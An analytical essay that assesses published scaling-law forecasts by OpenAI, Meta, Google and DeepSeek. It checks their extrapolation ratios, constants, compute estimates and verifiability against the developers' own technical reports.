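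The tail is also hard to measure. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proposed estimating it by fitting a smooth distribution to the observed pass rates. On simulated data, this recovered the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual method. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on real data, an earlier distribution-fitting method of this type consistently underestimated success at large numbers of attempts. The earlier method still did better than fitting a straight line to logarithms, which sometimes predicted success rates above 100 percent. Singh and Singh add that any such fit relies on an assumption about the tail that a fixed number of attempts cannot confirm.

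Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues suggest two reasons why power laws are so common in this area: designers choose benchmark problems with a spread of difficulty, and researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. The second is a mild form of post-selection, and it would affect a whole field even if every paper's reporting were complete.

### How similar forecasts have fared since

Building on GPT-4's forecast, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar law on Pythia, a public family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They used 128 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level). They fitted the law to models trained with less compute and tried to predict the performance of the model trained with the most.

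Their metric averages the pass rates before taking the logarithm, while OpenAI's takes the logarithm first. For pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, their method gives 0.69 and OpenAI's gives 1.20. Their metric converts directly into an ordinary score, and it stays finite as long as the model solves at least one problem. They also kept an irreducible term.

On GSM8K, forecasts from compute were reliable only when the target model used no more than about 100 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Even then, the error was around 10 percent of the negative logarithm. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding performance used a ratio of 1,000.

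The fitted constants could also be misleading about much better models, even if they describe small ones well. With one attempt per problem, the irreducible term for GSM8K was about 2, which would cap the pass rate at roughly 14 percent regardless of compute. GPT-4 scored 92.0 percent on the same benchmark, although the comparison is unfair because its training included part of GSM8K's training set and it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

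None of this shows that OpenAI's forecast was lucky. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues studied one model family, and many of their data points came from partly trained models, whereas OpenAI could train small models specifically to match the large one. OpenAI's selection of problems may also have helped. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues note that OpenAI's results suggest that taking subsets of problems or sorting them by difficulty improves forecasts, but they leave the question of which technique helps to future work.

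Krajewski and colleagues forecast the ordinary HumanEval pass rate directly, without buckets. Their average error on larger held-out models was 1.7 percentage points, or about 5 percent of the score. On a second coding benchmark, LBPP, the error was 1.5 points, which was 13 percent of the score because LBPP scores were lower. This test was much easier than OpenAI's because the extrapolation was short. They also released the losses and evaluation results, so others can try a longer extrapolation or a different formula on the same data.

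### A register that readers cannot open

OpenAI deserves credit for what it discloses in this short passage. It says that it registered the forecasts before training ended, states how many problems it excluded and how many buckets it used, and reports a missed forecast that nobody outside the company could have discovered. It also gives an example of a task on which extrapolation would have failed. The task came from a competition to find tasks where larger models do worse. Earlier models' performance on it had declined with scale, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

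A forecast that looks close on this chart was also reasonably close in pass rate, at least for these 23 problems. If the chart uses natural logarithms, which the report does not specify, a gap of 1 percent of the chart's height corresponds to a difference of about 5 percent in the typical pass rate, such as 63 percent instead of 60.

Pre-registration needs a date that others can confirm, but OpenAI gives no date, link or copy for the forecast it says it "registered", and does not say who kept the record. The record may have been a carefully controlled document or an entry in a shared file.

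Such a record could still be useful inside OpenAI because it would stop colleagues from misremembering what they had expected, and an auditor with access could compare it with the published chart. As with the loss forecast, outside readers have only OpenAI's statement of when the forecast was made. They also cannot confirm that the version in the report matches the original, or tell whether the record included forecasts for other benchmarks. Other forecasts would matter because, if there were many, some could succeed by chance. The public report mentions only HumanEval and the loss on OpenAI's code.

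## Llama 3: a forecast shown for one benchmark

Meta published its technical report on Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, on 23 July 2024. The largest model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI had withheld all three numbers for GPT-4. Meta also released the trained model, so anyone with enough hardware can measure the scores that Meta tried to forecast.

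Meta used one set of small training runs both to decide how large the flagship model should be and to forecast its performance on benchmarks. Meta shows a forecast for only one benchmark, ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

### The small runs

Meta chose ten compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and, at each, trained models of several sizes, ranging overall from 40 million to 16 billion parameters. At a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. With 10^21 FLOP, for example, a model with 1 billion parameters can train on about 167 billion tokens, and increasing its size to 4 billion parameters reduces that to about 42 billion. Loss is higher when the model is too small or has too few tokens than at a size in between, so a plot of loss against model size or tokens is U-shaped. Researchers call this an IsoFLOP curve because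 every point on it uses the same compute.

Meta fitted a parabola to each of the ten curves and took the lowest point as the compute-optimal model for that budget. Meta lists the learning rates, batch sizes and other settings of these runs, but shows the losses only as points on a chart. It also doesn't explain how it tuned the settings, and tuning made a large difference in the experiments of Lourie and colleagues.

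### From compute to accuracy

Meta made a two-step forecast:

1. It fitted a straight line that predicts the negative log-likelihood of the correct answers from training compute, using only the compute-optimal small models. Lower values are better, as with loss.
2. It fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, that predicts accuracy from the negative log-likelihood. For this it used the small models and also Llama 2, its previous family of models.

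The axis label on Meta's chart indicates that the log-likelihood is per character, so Llama 2 and Llama 3 models can share one curve. Values per token would not be directly comparable, because the two families divide text into tokens differently. On a sample of English text, a token averages 3.17 characters for Llama 2 and 3.94 for Llama 3.

Meta does not publish either formula or any of the fitted constants. The chart has compute on a logarithmic scale, so the line presumably predicts that the negative log-likelihood falls by the same amount for every tenfold increase in compute. Unlike OpenAI's law for loss, such a line has no floor and would eventually predict impossible negative values, though this may not matter over a limited range. Meta also does not explain which models supplied the points for the line. The lowest point of a parabola usually falls between the sizes a developer has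 trained, so Meta may have used the nearest model or trained another one.

As an invented example of how the two steps fit together, suppose the negative log-likelihood falls by 0.035 for every tenfold increase in compute, and accuracy rises along a sigmoid from 25 percent, the score for guessing, to 100 percent.

| Compute (FLOP) | Negative log-likelihood per character | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
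| 10^20 | 1.400 | 28.6% |
| 10^21 | 1.365 | 34.3% |
| 10^22 | 1.330 | 46.7% |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.205 | 95.9% |

A developer with only the first three rows can easily extend the line to 1.205. The curve is harder to extend, because the small models give almost no information about its upper part. A different sigmoid, which levels off at 85 percent instead of 100, fits all three small models to within 0.2 percentage points but forecasts 83 percent for the large model instead of 96.

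An older model with a negative log-likelihood of 1.25 would help to decide between the two curves, because it would score 86 percent if the first were right and 77 percent if the second were. The Llama 2 models could serve the same purpose for Meta's forecast.

### How far the forecast reached

Meta writes that its forecast "extrapolates over four orders of magnitude". The flagship used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest run used in the fit, which is 3.6 orders of magnitude, so the claim is correct only after rounding up. The ratio is between those of OpenAI's coding forecast (1,000) and its loss forecast (10,000).

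Only the line from compute to log-likelihood had to extend over this whole distance. The curve from log-likelihood to accuracy also used data from Llama 2 models, which were much closer to the flagship. According to Meta, the flagship took almost 50 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model, a gap of 1.7 orders of magnitude. The relevant gap for this curve is in log-likelihood, for which Meta gives no figures. Compute is only a rough guide to it, since the two families had different training data.

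Using Llama 2 was legitimate because Meta had finished it before training the flagship. But the small models alone had not predicted the accuracy, as a reader who sees "four orders of magnitude" might assume. The method also assumes that two models with the same log-likelihood on the answers have the same accuracy even if their training data differ. This is more plausible for the likelihood of the benchmark's own answers, which Meta measured, than for loss on general web text, because the former is much closer to accuracy. Patel and colleagues found that loss on general web text is a poor guide to reasoning scores across model families.

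Krajewski and colleagues found that, on their own models, a direct fit from compute to accuracy extrapolated better than a two-step forecast. But Meta could not have included the Llama 2 models in a direct fit, because the relation between compute and accuracy depends on the training data. Without those models, Meta would have had no data points between 10^22 FLOP and the flagship.

### Why a score near the ceiling is easy to forecast

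An error in the forecast log-likelihood matters much less for a benchmark on which the large model scores near the top, because the sigmoid flattens out there. The plain sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(-x)), shows how much less, with x rising as the log-likelihood improves. Suppose a developer's forecast of x is wrong by 0.5.

| True accuracy | Forecast if x is 0.5 too low | Forecast if x is 0.5 too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
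| 50% | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| 75% | 64.5% | 83.2% |
| 90% | 84.5% | 93.7% |
| 95% | 92.0% | 96.9% |

The same mistake moves the forecast by 12 points when the true accuracy is 50 percent, but by only 2 to 3 points when it is 95 percent. A chart of accuracy would therefore make the forecast at 95 percent look much better, even though the developer understood the model's progress no better in that case.

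Comparing the predicted and actual numbers of wrong answers, as a commenter did with the outside forecast of GPT-4's MMLU score, gives the opposite impression. A forecast of 92 percent when the true score is 95 percent overestimates the number of wrong answers by 60 percent, while a forecast of 37.8 percent when the true score is 50 percent overestimates it by only 24 percent.

ARC Challenge was close to its ceiling for models of this size. Meta's comparison of its finished models, after the additional training that turns them into assistants, includes these scores:

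| Benchmark | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC Challenge | 83.4% | 94.8% | 96.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 48.3% | 66.4% | 73.3% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.9% | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 32.8% | 46.7% | 51.1% |

A naive guess that the flagship would only match the 70-billion model is off by 2.1 points on ARC Challenge and by 4.4 to 6.9 points on the other three benchmarks. These scores were measured after the additional training, while Meta's method forecasts scores before it. *Introduction to Llama3*, an online summary of Meta's first Llama 3 release in April 2024, lists 93.0 percent on ARC Challenge for the 70-billion model before that training. If the flagship did at least as well at that stage, it scored between 93 and 100 percent.

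ARC Challenge may also be unusually predictable for reasons unrelated to the ceiling. When Krajewski and colleagues tested extrapolation on twelve benchmarks, ARC Challenge had the second-smallest average error, at 0.7 percentage points. The ceiling cannot explain this, because their absolute and relative errors imply that the larger models scored only around 52 percent. But the ceiling may still have made Meta's forecast more accurate, since Meta extrapolated much further than they did.

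The forecast is still some evidence for the method, because Meta avoided the kind of error shown in the invented example, where choosing the wrong sigmoid led to a miss of 13 points. A close match on GPQA, where the flagship scored near 50 percent, would have been much stronger evidence.

### The size and direction of the miss

Meta calls the forecast "quite accurate" and says it "only slightly underestimates" the flagship's final performance, but gives no numerical error for either log-likelihood or accuracy. Near the ceiling, "slightly" could describe quite different results. If the flagship scored 96 percent, a forecast of 95 would be excellent, while a forecast of 93 would overstate the error rate by 75 percent. Both would look close on a chart whose accuracy axis runs from about 30 to 100 percent.

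One plausible but unproven explanation for the underestimate is that the flagship's training ended with annealing, Meta's term for a final stage with a larger share of high-quality data. Meta does not mention such a stage for the small runs. It found that annealing on small amounts of high-quality code and mathematics could improve benchmark scores. In a separate experiment with the training questions of two mathematics benchmarks, however, annealing helped the 8-billion-parameter model considerably but barely helped the flagship.

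Meta reports that its forecast underestimated the flagship's performance on ARC Challenge. This is mildly reassuring, because the way Meta chose the flagship's training data could have made the forecast too high. Meta trained several small models on each candidate data mix (the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other material), predicted how a large model would perform, and used the results to select a mix. A developer who picks the mix with the best forecast will tend to pick one whose forecast is too high by luck.

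The selection process also means that Meta made many more forecasts than it published. Before settling on the mix, it trained a larger model on the leading candidate and evaluated it on several key benchmarks. That model would have been a natural first test of the forecasting method, at a fraction of the flagship's cost, but Meta does not report how its scores compared with the forecasts.

### No date and no other benchmarks

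In the chart's caption, Meta writes that the analysis lets it forecast a model's ARC Challenge results "before pre-training commences". Meta does not say there that it recorded this particular forecast before training the flagship, and it gives no date for the forecast. OpenAI's account of GPT-4 was more specific, although outsiders could not confirm it either.

The small runs probably came before the flagship run, because Meta used them to choose the flagship's size. But it could have later chosen the benchmark and the form of the curve, and decided to include Llama 2. In its April announcement, Meta (2024) published benchmark results from an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through a run) of its largest model, which was still training. Meta therefore knew roughly how the flagship was performing at least three months before it published the forecast. There is no evidence that it adjusted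 the forecast in response, but only a dated copy of the forecast could rule that out.

The same announcement is evidence that Meta forecast performance on benchmarks other than ARC Challenge. Meta wrote that scaling laws allowed it to predict the performance of its largest models on "key tasks" before training them, and gave the example of HumanEval, the coding benchmark that OpenAI had used. The July report describes the method as a way to forecast benchmark performance in general, but shows a forecast only for ARC Challenge.

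There may be an innocent reason for this. Krajewski and colleagues point out that a two-step forecast suits multiple-choice questions, where the likelihood of the correct option is easy to define, but that code has no obvious equivalent. Many different programs can solve the same problem, so the likelihood of one reference solution may be a poor guide to the pass rate. Meta may have forecast HumanEval in another way that it did not want to explain at length, or it may have considered ARC Challenge the clearest illustration for a report that covers a great deal besides forecasting. It is also possible that the HumanEval forecast was less accurate.

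Readers cannot tell which of these is right without seeing Meta's forecasts for every benchmark it tried. The developers of OLMo, an open model family, have published their own forecasts for several tasks.

### Recomputing the token forecast

Meta's other forecast is about how much data the flagship should have. It fitted a power law to the compute-optimal models from the ten budgets:

N*(C) = A·C^α

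Here C is compute in FLOP, and N* is the optimal number of training tokens, although N usually stands for parameters. Meta gives α as 0.53 and A as 0.29 in the text, and reports that the law suggests training a 402-billion-parameter model on 16.55 trillion tokens.

Putting 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP into the formula with these constants gives 10.5 trillion tokens, about a third less than Meta's figure. Ordinary rounding cannot explain the difference. The largest values that would round to 0.53 and 0.29 are just under 0.535 and 0.295, and even these give only 14.3 trillion.

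The label on Meta's own chart of the fit has an extra digit: α is 0.537 and A is 0.299.

| Constants | α | A | Forecast (trillion tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the text | 0.53 | 0.29 | 10.5 |
| Upper limit if Meta rounded | 0.535 | 0.295 | 14.3 |
| On the chart | 0.537 | 0.299 | 16.3 |
| Stated result | not given | not given | 16.55 |

The chart's constants reproduce the stated result to within 2 percent, and rounding in the third digit could explain the remaining difference. The numbers in the text match the chart's constants with the last digit cut off instead of rounded. Truncation would therefore explain the mismatch between the text and the chart, but Meta does not give a reason for it.

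Nearly all of the difference comes from the exponent. Because C is so large, raising α by only 0.007 multiplies the forecast by 1.51, while the change in A adds 3 percent. The mistake did not affect the flagship, since Meta evidently used the more precise values. But another developer who relied on the text would have concluded that the best use of the same compute was a model with about 605 billion parameters.

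There is also a smaller inconsistency. By the approximation C = 6ND, where N is again the number of parameters, training a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens requires 3.99 × 10^25 FLOP, 5 percent more than the budget. Meta may have counted compute slightly differently or rounded the budget.

Meta trained the flagship with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, close to the scaling law's recommendation. Meta chose both numbers, so the match doesn't show that the law found the best way to divide compute between model size and data.

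### A reanalysis of the IsoFLOP data

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, examined whether the law was wrong. They extracted the coordinates of the small runs from Meta's chart of IsoFLOP curves, using a technique that Besiroglu and colleagues had applied to DeepMind's charts. When they repeated Meta's procedure on these points, they got an exponent of 0.5368, which rounds to Meta's 0.537, so the extracted data were good enough to reproduce the fit.

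They then fitted the same data in another way. Instead of drawing a separate parabola for each budget, they fitted one formula to all the runs at once:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The other two terms are the losses due to limited model size and limited data, so A and α mean something different here than in Meta's token formula. A researcher who has the five constants can calculate the best way to divide any compute budget between parameters and tokens.

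Relative to this fit, Meta's method overestimated the optimal number of tokens by about 60 percent. Czech and colleagues estimate that a better division of compute between parameters and tokens could have reached the flagship's loss with 6.5 percent less compute. By the same calculation, the best model would have had roughly 600 billion parameters and been trained on 10 trillion tokens. These figures are close to the forecast from the truncated constants only by coincidence.

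A fitted parabola can misplace the minimum for two reasons. First, an IsoFLOP curve is not exactly a parabola, and if loss responds differently to model size than to data, the curve is lopsided and the fitted minimum shifts. Second, developers have to guess where the minimum will be when they choose which sizes to train, and the fit can be wrong if most of the models fall on one side of it. An error that is the same at every budget changes the forecast by a constant factor, but one that drifts from budget to budget also changes the exponent, so its effect grows with extrapolation.

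For Llama 3, the second problem seems to matter more. The fitted surface is nearly symmetric, and when Czech and colleagues simulated runs on it and deliberately let the choice of sizes drift, the drift wasted only 0.2 percent of the budget. They conclude that the real runs had larger problems than the simulated ones. When they removed off-center points and budgets where the curve was too flat to locate a minimum, the parabola method gave almost the same answer as their direct fit. They developed these filters after Meta's results were public, so the results may have influenced their choice of filters, but they applied the same procedure to six experiments.

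They estimate that the misallocation cost $1.4 million, with a 90 percent interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour and 50 percent of the chip's maximum speed. The central figure looks about half as large as it should be. Meta reports that 400 trillion operations per second was 41 percent of the maximum, so 50 percent is about 490 trillion. At that speed, 6.5 percent of the budget would cost about $2.8 million. The 6.5 percent figure does not depend on this calculation, but the interval implies a range for it of roughly 2 to 14 percent.

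The estimate, if right, also supports Meta's observation that the IsoFLOP curves become flatter as the compute budget grows. Meta concluded from this that the flagship's performance would not be very sensitive to the exact division of compute, and a 60 percent error in the token count that wastes only 6.5 percent of the compute is consistent with that. For the same reason, a misplaced minimum probably had little effect on the ARC Challenge forecast, although both forecasts start from the same compute-optimal models. Erring toward a smaller model is also less harmful than erring toward a larger one, because a smaller model takes less compute to run once it is trained.

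The study assumes that its formula for loss holds at the flagship's scale, which is 3,800 times that of the largest run in the data. Nobody has tested this assumption by training a 600-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 10 trillion tokens.

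## Gemini and DeepSeek: what two model families publish about scaling

OpenAI and Meta each published at least one forecast next to its result. Google and DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights (trained parameters), also write about scaling in their technical reports. Both explain how they chose model sizes and settings, and compare finished models of different sizes. Google also claims to have become better at predicting performance. These statements can resemble forecasts, but readers can check a forecast only if it states the predicted result.

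### How Google planned the first Gemini models

*Gemini*, Google's technical report of December 2023, introduces four models: Ultra, Pro and two versions of Nano, which is small enough to run on a user's device. The chapters on architecture, training, data and text benchmarks contain no predicted loss or score for any of these models, but they mention two decisions that Google based on an established scaling method or on smaller experiments.

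Google chose the number of training tokens for its largest Gemini models by following DeepMind's Chinchilla approach, as Meta later did for Llama 3. This approach produces a recommended split between model size and data. Google could have tested that recommendation at full scale only by training a second Gemini Ultra with the same compute and a different split.

Outsiders cannot see what the recommendation was, because Google gives no size, token count or compute for Ultra or Pro. Any one of the three would have let them estimate the other two. Li and colleagues mention a common rule of thumb, based on the Chinchilla work, of 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, C = 6ND becomes C = 120N², so a run of 10^25 FLOP would produce a model with about 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. But Google may have made its own fit and found a different ratio.

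The second decision was the data mix, which Google chose using ablations (experiments that change one ingredient at a time) on smaller models. Google was implicitly forecasting that the best mix for a small model would also be the best for Ultra. It does not say how small the models were, which mixes it compared or how much better the best one performed. Google also increased the share of domain-relevant data towards the end of training, so a small run would have been a fair test only if it followed the same schedule.

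Google gives sizes only for the two Nano models, which have 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters. It writes that Pro took a matter of weeks to train and used "a fraction of the Ultra's resources", but doesn't say how large the fraction was. OpenAI's chart for GPT-4, by contrast, showed the compute of each small model relative to GPT-4's.

### Why a trend across finished models is not a forecast

Google's report also charts performance across the Gemini family by capability. According to the caption, the results are "normalized by the Gemini Pro model", so each model's score is shown relative to Pro's. The scores come from more than 50 benchmarks in six groups, including factuality, reasoning and mathematics. Google observes consistent gains with model size, but the caption doesn't mention compute or a prediction.

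Google could describe this trend only after it had trained and tested every model, whereas a forecast would have stated Ultra's scores beforehand. A smooth trend is also weak evidence that anyone could have forecast them. A curve with three adjustable constants can fit most sets of three points exactly, so with four models, only one point is left to test the fit.

*ArchSpace* (2026), a study of language-model architectures, shows what else a test requires. It first compares its scaling law with the runs used to fit it. Then it freezes the fitted coefficients, trains models at larger compute budgets with the same setup and validation data, and reports the relative error for each:

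error = L̂/L - 1

Here L̂ is the predicted loss and L is the measured loss, so a positive error means the model did better than predicted. The results also mark the models larger than any in the original runs. Otherwise, a reader could mistake success within the fitted range for successful extrapolation.

A researcher can imitate this test with finished models by leaving the largest one out of the fit. This is weaker evidence, because the researcher can choose the fit after seeing the result. The Gemini family is also poorly suited to this test. Google trained the Nano models by distillation, teaching them to imitate larger Gemini models, so their scores depend partly on models that a forecaster would be trying to predict. Google also trained its smaller models on significantly more tokens, to get the best performance from models that need little compute to run.

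The Gemini family can be a misleading guide to how accuracy changes with model size. With five worked examples in the prompt, the four models score 45.9, 55.8, 71.8 and 83.7 percent on MMLU. If accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of size, the line through the two Nano models would reach Ultra's score at 17 billion parameters, which is implausibly small for a model that Google trained on a large fleet of chips in several data centers.

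Google also tested the models on a harder set of 150 questions from recent American mathematics competitions. The smaller models scored close to random, so their accuracies would not have helped predict that Ultra would solve 32 percent. Log-likelihoods might have shown some progress, but *Gemini* gives only accuracies for this test.

### Which Gemini scores a forecast could have used

After training Gemini, Google searched the training data for leaked benchmark material, found what it calls minor issues, and decided not to report results on some benchmarks. It gives the example of LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage.

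It also reported results for HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, in only one setting. Google had found that a hundred more training steps on website extracts related to HellaSwag's training questions could raise its models' scores.

| HellaSwag setting | Gemini Pro | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten examples in the prompt, no additional steps | 84.7% | 87.8% | 95.3% |
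| One example, after the additional steps for Gemini | 89.6% | 96.0% | 92.3% |

Google's main model comparison uses the first row, in which Ultra trails GPT-4 by 7.5 points, though the second row's result is also in the text. Google made this choice after it knew the results, but the choice did not favor its own model. Discarding a contaminated benchmark is also reasonable, but it would remove any forecast made for that benchmark. A developer that publishes forecasts should therefore include those it made for discarded benchmarks. Nothing in the report suggests that Google had forecast its results on LAMBADA or HellaSwag.

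The HellaSwag experiment also suggests that a benchmark forecast can be wrong for reasons unrelated to scaling. Part of the 8-point difference for Ultra may come from the different number of examples, but Google concludes that the composition of the training data affects the results. Results from small models would predict such a score well only if those models' training data contained a comparable share of the relevant websites.

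The scoring method also matters. Google's headline MMLU result for Ultra is 90.0 percent, but the model scored 83.7 percent in the simpler test with five examples. For the higher score, Ultra wrote out its reasoning 32 times and gave the consensus answer if enough attempts agreed; otherwise, it answered without reasoning. A forecast of 87 percent would have been about 3 points too low by the first method and about 3 points too high by the second. A developer that had not fixed the method in advance could present the forecast as either an underestimate or an overestimate.

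### The claim about prediction in Gemini 2.5

Google comes closer to discussing forecasts in its July 2025 report, *Gemini 2.5*. In a passage on code, it says that it has improved its "ability to accurately predict model performance". This implies that Google makes such predictions, but the passage gives no predicted score, method or error. To support the claim, Google would have needed to compare the errors of its earlier and later forecasts on similar tasks.

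The passage instead gives the scores of finished models. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose from 30.5 to 74.2 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and from 34.2 to 67.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. These scores are evidence that the newer model is better, but they don't show what scores Google had predicted.

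The two generations do not form a scaling trend either. From one to the next, Google changed the architecture, improved the data, used more compute for training after the main run, and trained the model to reason before answering. We cannot separate the effect of additional compute alone from the combined gain.

Google describes Gemini 2.5 as a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Its account of the architecture and data omits the number of parameters and training tokens, so outsiders can't calculate training compute with C = 6ND. Google reports that it trained on several groups of 8,960 chips, and that the chips spent 93.4 percent of the time on computation. But it doesn't give the number of groups or the length of the run, so outsiders also can't use the method Epoch AI used for GPT-4, which estimates compute from the hardware.

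### What surveys report about DeepSeek's first scaling laws

DeepSeek published fitted formulas with *DeepSeek LLM* in January 2024. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey whose later versions cover DeepSeek, describes the experiments behind them. DeepSeek used eight compute budgets from 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and tried ten combinations of model size and data at each. The survey lists four results, where C is compute:

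- Best batch size = 0.2920·C^0.3271
- Best learning rate = 0.3118·C^(-0.1250)
- Best model size M = 0.1715·C^0.5243
- Best amount of data D = 5.8316·C^0.4757

In the third formula, M must be the compute per token, which is roughly six times the number of parameters. Someone who read M as a parameter count would train models about six times too large. Multiplying the third formula by the fourth gives almost exactly C, because 0.1715 × 5.8316 is 1.0001 and the exponents add up to 1. If M were the number of parameters, the product would be about C/6. This reading agrees with Li and colleagues, who report that DeepSeek introduced a measure called non-embedding FLOPs per token. The measure leaves out the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, and includes the extra compute that long texts need.

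At the largest of the eight budgets, the formulas give about 1.6 billion parameters and 32 billion training tokens. Like Google's token counts, these figures are recommendations, and none of the four formulas predicts a loss or a score.

DeepSeek's first two formulas can still make a forecast of loss more reliable. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (Zhang, Wen and Ma, 2026) explains that standard scaling laws assume well-tuned hyperparameters in both the small runs and the large one. If a developer chooses a poor learning rate for the large run, its loss will be higher than the curve predicts, even if the curve is right. DeepSeek uses the formulas to try to avoid this.

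DeepSeek may also have made an actual forecast in 2024. Li and colleagues list performance prediction among the purposes of DeepSeek's scaling laws and mark the laws as validated. They explain that most papers with this mark extrapolated to larger models and checked whether the results followed the law. Their entry for DeepSeek does not give the target, the extrapolation ratio or the error. According to the entry, DeepSeek did not specify its curve-fitting method or provide code, measured scores or checkpoints, so outsiders could not have repeated the fit.

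### DeepSeek-V4 and the 6ND estimate

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. The table of contents lists no section on scaling laws or forecasts, and the chapter on pre-training (the main training run) contains no predicted loss or score. DeepSeek publishes much more about its models than Google does, including the number of layers, learning rates, batch sizes and amount of training data.

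This makes it possible to estimate training compute. For each token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about another 4, which is where the 6 in C = 6ND comes from. In a mixture-of-experts model, N should be the number of active parameters, because the others do no work on that token. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

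6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The same calculation for V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion tokens, gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. For V4-Pro, using total instead of active parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, 33 times too high. By the active-parameter estimate, V4-Pro took about a quarter of the training compute of Llama 3's largest model.

The estimate leaves out attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones and needs more compute as texts get longer. In a conventional model as wide as V4-Pro, attention would add about 10 percent to the 6ND figure for texts of 4,000 tokens, the length at which DeepSeek began training. At 1 million tokens, the final length, it would add about 24 times the 6ND figure. V4-Pro avoids most of this computation by compressing earlier text and, in some layers, attending to only selected parts of it.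 DeepSeek does not say how many tokens it used at each length, so 10^25 FLOP is a reasonable rough estimate, though probably somewhat low.

An outside estimate for an earlier model suggests that such calculations can work well. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from DeepSeek-V3's architecture that the model has 38 billion active parameters and took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. This implied about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The cost estimate was less accurate, at $2.9 million instead of $5.6 million, mainly because it used a price of about $1.16 per chip-hour, while DeepSeek's figures imply $2. The paper concludes that DeepSeek's architecture still follows earlier scaling laws, but this conclusion is about the cost of training, since the paper's formulas do not directly predict performance.

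### Comparing the old formulas with the new models

A reader with an estimate of compute can put V4's figures into DeepSeek's 2024 formulas. The table below assumes that the batch-size formula gives a number of tokens, and divides M by six to get the number of parameters.

| Setting | V4-Flash, formula | V4-Flash, actual | V4-Pro, formula | V4-Pro, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00028 | 0.00027 | 0.00023 | 0.00020 |
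| Largest batch (million tokens) | 28 | 75.5 | 44 | 94.4 |
| Active parameters (billion) | 177 | 13 | 360 | 49 |
| Training tokens (trillion) | 2.4 | 32 | 4.5 | 33 |

The learning rates are surprisingly close, given that training V4-Pro took about 32,000 times as much compute as the largest of the old experiments. DeepSeek may still use a version of its old rule, or the match may be a coincidence. DeepSeek trained most of V4-Pro's parameters with Muon, a newer training algorithm, but scaled Muon's steps so that it could reuse learning rates from the more common AdamW.

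The sizes, however, are far apart. V4-Pro has about a seventh of the active parameters that the formula gives, and DeepSeek trained it on about seven times as many tokens. DeepSeek fitted the formulas to an earlier architecture and different data, and they leave out the cost of running the finished model, which favors a smaller one. The table does not test a forecast, because DeepSeek chose all the settings in it, as Meta did with Llama 3's size and token count.

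DeepSeek's benchmark scores also show how a trend across finished models can be misleading. DeepSeek compares its two new models with their predecessor, V3.2, all before additional training as assistants. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, SimpleQA Verified tests factual recall, and BigCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | Active parameters | MMLU-Pro | SimpleQA Verified | BigCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
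| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 68.3% | 30.1% | 56.8% |
| V3.2 | 37 billion | 65.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 73.5% | 55.2% | 59.2% |

A straight line through the first two models' scores, with size on a logarithmic scale, would predict 28 percent for V4-Pro on SimpleQA Verified, which is 27 points too low, and 66 percent on BigCodeBench, which is almost 7 points too high. V3.2 differs from the new models in architecture and data as well as size, so the line reflects all three differences.

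*DeepSeek-V4* reports notable instability during training, with sudden spikes in the loss. DeepSeek responded by limiting extreme values inside the model and, when a spike occurred, by returning to a slightly earlier point in training and temporarily changing how the model assigned tokens to experts. DeepSeek says these measures did not compromise performance. If it had published a forecast of V4's loss based on stable small runs, and the final loss had matched, readers would also have had direct evidence for this claim.

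### What published weights make possible

Like Meta, DeepSeek has released its trained models, so outsiders can repeat its benchmark tests or measure the models' loss on any text they choose. Google offers Gemini through its own services, in versions that have had additional training. Outsiders can test how well those versions answer questions, but forecasts from small training runs are usually about the model before the additional training.

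Access to the weights makes DeepSeek's results easier to check, but it does not reveal a forecast that DeepSeek never published. Suppose DeepSeek had predicted a loss of 1.50 for V4-Pro and the actual loss was 1.60. An outsider with the weights and the same test text could measure the actual loss but could not recover the prediction from them. The outsider also could not reconstruct the prediction by repeating the small runs, because DeepSeek describes its training data only in general terms.

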